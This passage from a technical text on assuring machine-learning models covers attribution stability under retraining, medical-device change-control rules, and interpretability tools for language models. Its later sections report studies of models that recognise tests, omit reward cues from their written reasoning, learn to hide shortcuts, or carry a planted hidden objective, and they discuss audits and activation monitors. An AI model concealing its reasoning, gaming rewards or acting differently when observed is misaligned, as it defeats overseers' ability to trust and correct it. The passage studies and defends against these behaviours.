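Retraining a model can also change its attributions, even if the world has not changed. McDermid and colleagues' ventilator networks were almost equally accurate but weighted the patients' characteristics differently, and the algorithms compared in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* led to different insights from the same data. These experiments changed the model's design or the algorithm, whereas a manufacturer usually keeps both and adds some data. This may alter the explanations less, so the manufacturer has to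 measure the effect for its own product.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be when brightness (b) and contrast (c) vary together, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian detector. Suppose that both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.98, and that a pedestrian's true visibility is

y = (b + c)/2 + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.25. One training run produces a model that predicts b, and the next a model that predicts c. The mean squared error of each is

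0.25 + (1 − 0.98)/2 = 0.26,

so the two are exactly as accurate as each other and almost as good as the best possible model. Their SHAP rankings are opposite. If engineers took the first model as the baseline for NDCG, the second would score 0.63, far below the threshold for an alert.

The difference between the two models' attributions is meaningful because it indicates which change in conditions each model is exposed to. Suppose that a new camera makes every image brighter by one unit without making anyone easier to see. The squared error of the first model rises from 0.26 to 1.26, while that of the second stays at 0.26. Testing on held-out images from the old camera could not have distinguished the models, but the attributions could. An engineer who knows that the camera supplier is about to change therefore has good reason to prefer the second model.

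### Comparing an old version with a new one

Explanations vary between training runs, so engineers need to know the normal amount of variation before they can interpret a difference between versions. They can measure it by retraining the old version several times on the same data with different random starting weights, then computing NDCG between the approved version's explanations and those of each rerun. If the reruns score between 0.82 and 1, a new version that scores 0.85 is within the normal range. If the reruns all score above 0.97, a score of 0.85 probably means that the new data have changed what the model relies on.

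The reruns take computing time. With 19 reruns, the chance that a new version scores lowest of the 20 by luck is 5%. With five reruns, the chance is one in six, which is weak evidence but much better than no comparison. For a very large network, even five reruns may take too much computing time, and the developers may have to settle for retraining only its last layers.

A comparison of overall accuracy can also hide new failures. After Fahmy and colleagues retrained the gaze network, it made about 370 fewer errors on the test images. Retraining could have fixed 370 errors and introduced none, or fixed 1,370 and introduced 1,000, and the improvement in accuracy would be the same. An assessor should therefore ask for the images that the old version classified correctly and the new one misclassifies.

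Explanations are useful for examining this list. If the new errors are scattered, they may be ordinary effects of retraining. If most of them fall into one cluster, such as drivers with their heads turned, the network may have learned something wrong from the new data. The engineers can then compare attributions for the same photographs under both versions and remove the suspected cue to see whether the old answers return.

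Reviewers who compare heatmaps side by side without such a test may take a new version's more sensible-looking heatmaps as progress. Akter and colleagues found, using brain scans, that such heatmaps need not be more faithful. It is safer to compare a measured effect, such as how often removing the shadow beside the nose changes the answer. If that figure rises from 3% for the approved version to 11% for the new one, the new version depends more on the shadow, regardless of how its heatmaps look.

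### How medical regulators handle change

If every retrained model needed a new approval, manufacturers would have a reason to leave outdated models in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets them seek approval for planned changes in advance. The current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. As the FDA's December 2024 version describes it, a plan generally has three parts:

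- a description of the specific modifications that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan with the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without filing a new application for each one. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may propose another way to comply with the law.

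The maker of a hypothetical model that warns of sepsis might plan to retrain it every six months on records from new hospitals. The protocol would state which records qualify, how retraining works, what accuracy the new version must reach, and how hospitals will receive the update. Replacing the model's inputs with a different kind of measurement would fall outside the protocol and need a separate review.

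These arrangements focus on performance. The protocol has four components, which are data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and none is dedicated to explanations. A manufacturer could still include an explanation test under performance evaluation, and should do so if the original safety case relied on one. For example, the safety case might cite evidence that the sepsis model makes proper use of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. After the first update, that evidence no longer supports the claim, even if the new version meets every accuracy target.

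Britain is moving in a similar direction. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, appeared on 10 September 2026. According to a health technology press article, HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that current rules suit unchanging products that regulators can assess at a single point in time. It warned that the rules make it hard to keep AI models up to date, and asked the MHRA for a clear way to authorise changes in advance.

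The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that when the commissioners discussed change control plans in March, they asked what performance data regulators can see through such a plan. They agreed on the need to consider how to connect the plans with post-market surveillance, the monitoring of devices already in use. This addresses a weakness of planning in advance, since a manufacturer can describe how it will retrain a model but not how patients or treatments will have changed by then.

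The government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), describes a proposal to authorise new models in stages. Hospitals would use them under close supervision until they were proven, and regulators would require continuous monitoring instead of a single approval. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) also lists a proposal that the MHRA should be able to identify each AI device in use and its version. Without this information, a hospital could not tell whether an explanation in the safety file applies to the model it is using.

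Here too the emphasis is on performance. HTN reports recommendations for more regular performance reports and for a way for manufacturers to report that a device is getting worse. None of the main proposals in the announcement requires an explanation of how a model reaches its outputs. "Transparency" in these proposals mostly means telling patients when AI is involved in their care and letting the public look up safety information. The commission also calls for transparency towards the people who use a device, which manufacturers could provide partly through explanations. The emphasis on performance has some public support. Accuracy was the top priority for the 78 people who took part in Health Foundation workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York.

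The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a timetable for all the recommendations by spring 2027. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, in which manufacturers try out devices and rules under supervision. Its third phase will focus on surveillance after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Trials there could include explanation tests, which would show whether such tests catch anything that performance reports miss.

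### A release checklist

Before each release, and whenever monitoring raises an alert, engineers can work through these steps:

1. Record the versions of the model, the data and the explanation software, along with the baseline for the attributions.
2. Decide which of the changes in the table have occurred. There may be several.
3. Set the limits for passing before looking at any results.
4. Repeat the tests and explanations listed for each change.
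5. Update the assurance case, and mark any claim whose evidence has lapsed.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Explanations to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: a new mix of tested conditions | Recalculate accuracy from the separate results for each condition | Global attributions for the new mix |
| Inputs: conditions missing from the test set | Accuracy in the new conditions, and whether the alarm for unfamiliar inputs works there | Removal of suspected cues from new images; clusters of the new failures |
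| Relation between inputs and correct outputs | Accuracy on freshly labelled cases | Expert review of whether the features in use still make sense |
| Retrained model | All accuracy tests, on data that did not guide the retraining; a list of newly wrong cases | Faithfulness checks, cue removal and failure clusters; comparison with reruns of the old version |
| Conditions of use | Hazard analysis, and accuracy against the new requirement | A trial with the new users, under their time limits |

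If a retrained model fails one of these checks, the manufacturer can keep the old version in service while the developers look for the cause. But if the inputs or the right answers have changed, the old version is wrong too, so the manufacturer has to restrict the model's use until a new version passes, for example by switching off the gaze detector for drivers in mirrored glasses.

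## Explaining language models to those who must approve them

Repeating every check before each release is harder with a language model, a network that generates text one small piece (a token) at a time. Suppose a hospital wants to use one to answer doctors' questions about patients' records and to draft discharge letters. The gaze network has eight possible outputs, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token outputs, and a letter may need several hundred tokens. Two letters can differ in every sentence and both be right, and a single letter can give the right diagnosis but the wrong dose. Testers therefore have to define what an error is before they can measure how often errors occur, and they usually need doctors as the test oracle.

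Suppliers also replace language models often, and a hospital that uses one over the internet may not notice that its test results have lapsed.

A long series of successful tests is weaker evidence for a language model than for the gaze network. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. The calculation that called for 30,000 tests without a failure assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, even more successes than that may reveal little about how it will treat real patients.

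Unlike the gaze network, however, a language model can produce explanations of its answers in words. Engineers can compare these with evidence from inside the language model's network.

| Source of explanation | What engineers read | Access they need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Text that the model generates before its answer | The model's complete text output | It can omit what determined the answer |
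| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features, which people have to name | The network's internal activity | Many features have no clear meaning |
| Text translation | Short descriptions of internal activity in ordinary sentences | The network's internal activity | Details in the descriptions can be false |

### Written reasoning as evidence

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient can take ibuprofen. A model that reasons in writing works as follows:

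1. It receives the question and the patient's record.
2. It generates text about the case, such as "the patient takes a blood thinner".
3. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so this text can influence the answer.
4. It generates the answer, and a person or a monitoring program can check the reasoning for errors.

Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the later explanation cannot have influenced the answer. But the network also computes internally at every token, and the results need not appear in the text. Written reasoning may therefore be a justification without being the rationale, in the terms of ISO/IEC's draft. Engineers can investigate by editing the reasoning, for instance by deleting the sentence that mentions the blood thinner, and letting the model continue. If the answer stays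 the same, the model did not depend on that sentence, although it may have used the same fact from the record.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a model not mentioning something that influenced its answer. The researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line to its instructions that assigned a reward to even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They note that this behaviour is sensitive to the exact prompt, so the example shows that such omissions happen, but not how often.

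Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In an invented example, a model takes 150 shortcuts, such as copying an old discharge letter, in 1,000 tasks and mentions 100 of them in its reasoning. If its developers penalise every mention, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them. It might then take 140 shortcuts and mention only 20. An assessor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a fall of 80%, although the unmentioned ones had risen from 50 to 120.

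More capable models may also need less written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Engineers who have shown that one version's reasoning is informative therefore have to show it again for the next. They also cannot rely on readers to notice whether the reasoning is still informative, since the participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning helpful.

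### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Engineers with access to the network can record its activations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each token or image patch. One number usually contributes to many unrelated ideas, so engineers learn little from reading the numbers individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one idea.

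Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, trained one on CLIP, the model that matches images with phrases. The method has four steps:

1. An encoder multiplies the activation z by a table of weights and sets negative results to zero. This gives the strengths h of 49,152 features.
2. A decoder multiplies h by a second table to produce ẑ, a reconstruction of z.
3. Training adjusts both tables to minimise ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × Σ hₘ, where the sum runs over all the features.
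4. People look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what they share.

The first term in step 3 rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. If λ is 0.1, three features with strengths of 2, 1 and 1 and a squared error of 0.3 give a loss of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Twenty features with strengths of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.1 give a loss of 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so training favours the slightly less accurate description with fewer features.

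A short description can still be hard to understand. Ma and colleagues examined the 2,458 features with the highest average strength and found that only 25.5% had top images showing a consistent class of object, such as an acoustic guitar. Among the strongest 1% of features, 44.1% did. Some of the features without a consistent object class may represent a visual style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders can have unpredictable gaps, so a network may represent a hazard even if an engineer finds no feature for it.

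Features can still help predict errors. Ma and colleagues averaged the feature strengths over each image, kept the 300 largest and trained a small network to predict whether CLIP had classified the image correctly. They then trained the autoencoder and the network together. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.776 for the best alternative. On the easier CIFAR-10, it reached 0.939, compared with 0.917 for the alternative.

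They also compared the 1,000 most frequently active features in correctly and incorrectly classified images. For correct classifications, 703 of these features belonged to particular object classes, but for errors on unaltered images only 586 did, and features shared by many classes replaced the others. An engineer could use this pattern to look for a cause, but the comparison alone does not establish one.

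Ma and colleagues used the same kinds of blur, noise and deliberate attack to make the training and test images, so the results do not show whether the predictor would recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure. They did not use medical images or test whether the features help a person judge a model.

### Translating internal activity into text

Naming thousands of features takes a lot of work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid it by training a language model to describe activations in sentences. They call the result a natural language autoencoder, and it works like this:

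1. The researchers run the model under study on a text and record the activation at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

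As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers cannot check a description directly and use the reconstruction as a substitute. They report its quality as

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations).

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means it reconstructs the activation perfectly. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.70. The systems in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

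A description can score well without being truthful, because the two copies could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. A description could also score well by summarising text that an engineer can already read, especially since the researchers first trained both copies on summaries.

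Some of their experiments address this second doubt. In the test with odd and even numbers, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a change in a random direction had less effect. The text on the screen stayed the same, so the descriptions had captured something the model used. A similar edit to the planned rhyme of a poem worked only about half the time.

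The descriptions have also led engineers to a fault in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the message mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not prevent the Russian answer. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

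Details in the descriptions are much less reliable. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text did not mention. General themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. If descriptions of a hospital model's activity repeatedly refer to a blood thinner, an engineer should take the theme seriously but check the record before believing the name of the drug. These comparisons cover only claims about the input text, because there is no text against which to check claims about what the model has inferred or intends.

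Engineers can compare the descriptions with the output of other tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions agreed strongly with sparse-autoencoder features but were often more specific. Another option is the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present it in *Circuits Updates* as preliminary work.

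### Detecting signs that a model recognises a test

Text translation may help with the problem that Bengio and colleagues describe. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the testers observe whether it blackmails the engineer. Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a translation of its internal activity into text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do in a real office.

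To estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations at 50 random tokens in each conversation into text descriptions. They flagged the conversation if any description referred to an evaluation. Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so they checked whether the share of flagged conversations changed as expected. It was higher for test conversations than for real ones, and it fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

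The method flagged two of 50 real programming conversations, both about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%. The rule also makes a false alarm more likely as the number of descriptions grows. If one description in 1,000 wrongly referred to a test, and such mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in 50 descriptions would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. An assessor who compares two versions should therefore translate the same number of tokens for each.

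### Auditing a model with a planted objective

These examples show that the tools can find something, but an assessor also needs to know how often they find a fault that nobody has pointed out. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they planted such a fault in a language model. They trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that this training had not rewarded. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned reward models prefer.

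Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it. The successful teams used methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The experiment shows that a blind audit can succeed, but it does not show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the teams with access to the network's internals also had the data. Three successes in four attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

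Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this model again in 2026, using AI agents as the auditors. Agents equipped with text translation found the root cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents with the comparison tools. They could succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the behaviour, and the researchers had not trained the translator on that data. This is stronger evidence for an internal tool than the 2025 result, since the auditors could not have found the answer in the documents. Being able to audit without the training data would also matter to a hospital's assessor, because suppliers rarely hand it over.

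Both audits examined a single model with one planted objective, and the 2026 auditors were AI agents, so the results do not show how often human assessors using the tool would find an accidental fault.

### Medical models that combine images and text

A hospital might also want a model that answers questions about X-rays, using both the image and the patient's notes. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways such models fail. A misleading sentence in the notes can override a correct reading of the image, as when an X-ray shows pneumonia but the words "no cough reported" lead the model to rule it out. A model may also give a definite diagnosis when the relevant part of the image is missing.

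They traced these failures to attention heads, parts of a layer that bring information from other words or image patches to the current position. For misleading text, the method measures how strongly the model prefers the wrong answer:

δ = ln p(wrong answer) − ln p(right answer).

Suppose δ is −2 without the misleading sentence and +1 with it, a shift of 3. The software runs the model again with the sentence but replaces one layer's activity with a copy from the run without it. If δ is now −1, the remaining shift is 1, and the layer scores 3 − 1 = 2. In the highest-scoring layers, the software then switches off one head at a time. It selects heads whose removal weakens the effect of the sentence but lowers accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly. A similar search finds heads whose removal makes the model answer "unknown" more often when part of the image is masked.

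The table shows the results for Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model with 1,152 heads. The researchers switched off six of them for each kind of failure.

| Measure | Original model | Six random heads off | Six selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed misleading text placed before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Followed misleading text placed just before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
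| Answered "unknown" when part of the image was masked | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary cases after the repair for text | 100% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy on clear images after the repair for masking | 100% | 88.4% | 90.7% |

The original accuracy is 100% because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's behaviour far more than switching off random ones. This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the failures, though they may also have other functions.

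The paper's summary describes the repair for text as doing negligible damage to ordinary answers. That description relies partly on a measure of newly wrong answers, which the paper defines to count only cases with misleading text. On ordinary cases, the repairs lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points across three models. The paper also gives two figures for accuracy on clear images with six random heads turned off, 88.4% in one comparison and 96.9% in another. If the second is right, turning off the selected heads did more damage than turning off random ones.

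Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how common the problem is. The repair for text placed before the question corrects 30.3% of the cases with misleading text, after subtracting the few it makes worse, and spoils 3.6% of the ordinary ones. If s is the share of cases with misleading text and all errors are equally harmful, the repair helps when

30.3 × s > 3.6 × (1 − s),

which means when s is above about 11%. For masked images, the corresponding figure is about 25%. Few hospitals would accept that many unusable images in the first place, so the second repair makes sense mainly if a wrong diagnosis is much worse than an unnecessary "unknown".

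The hospital would also have to measure s and the failure rates itself. Zhu and colleagues wrote the misleading sentences from a template and masked the images with black patches. They say they kept only cases in which the misleading sentence had changed the model's answer, yet the original model followed it in only 44.6% of the reported cases in one position. These rates therefore do not show how often the failure occurs with real notes. They also acknowledge that clinical thresholds need human validation for each deployment.

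Retraining is a reasonable alternative. When the researchers trained the same model to prefer answers that resist misleading text, it followed the text in 19.5% of cases and kept 97.4% of its ordinary accuracy. Either method produces a new version of the model, so the hospital has to repeat the checks for a retrained model.

### Internal tools in developers' safety work

Two large developers have changed what they expect from research on the inner workings of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards practical problems with measurable progress. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted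 behaviour and monitoring activations for problems that do not show in the model's text.

Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying activation monitors has become more urgent because models may reveal less in their written reasoning. Even a fairly good monitor needs other safeguards, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a hidden problem, and a monitor catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of normal conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 80 of the 100 problems and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to examine about 126 alerts for each real problem they found, and the monitor would still miss 20 problems.

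Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer can combine such evidence in an argument. Like an assurance case, it divides its conclusion into numbered claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that departs from the developers' intentions) is low. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A hospital's assessor could ask which claims depend on written reasoning and which on internal tools, and whether Anthropic tested those tools on the model version the hospital will use.

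A hospital that reaches a model only over the internet would need the supplier's cooperation to run tools that examine the model's internals. Otherwise, it would need a model with published weights, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and some trained translators. But it can test how misleading text affects a model without access to the internals. Staff can take questions with known answers, add a false sentence to the notes and count how often the model's answer changes. They should try the sentence in several places, since Hulu-Med 4B followed false sentences more than twice as often when they came just before the answer as when they came before the question.
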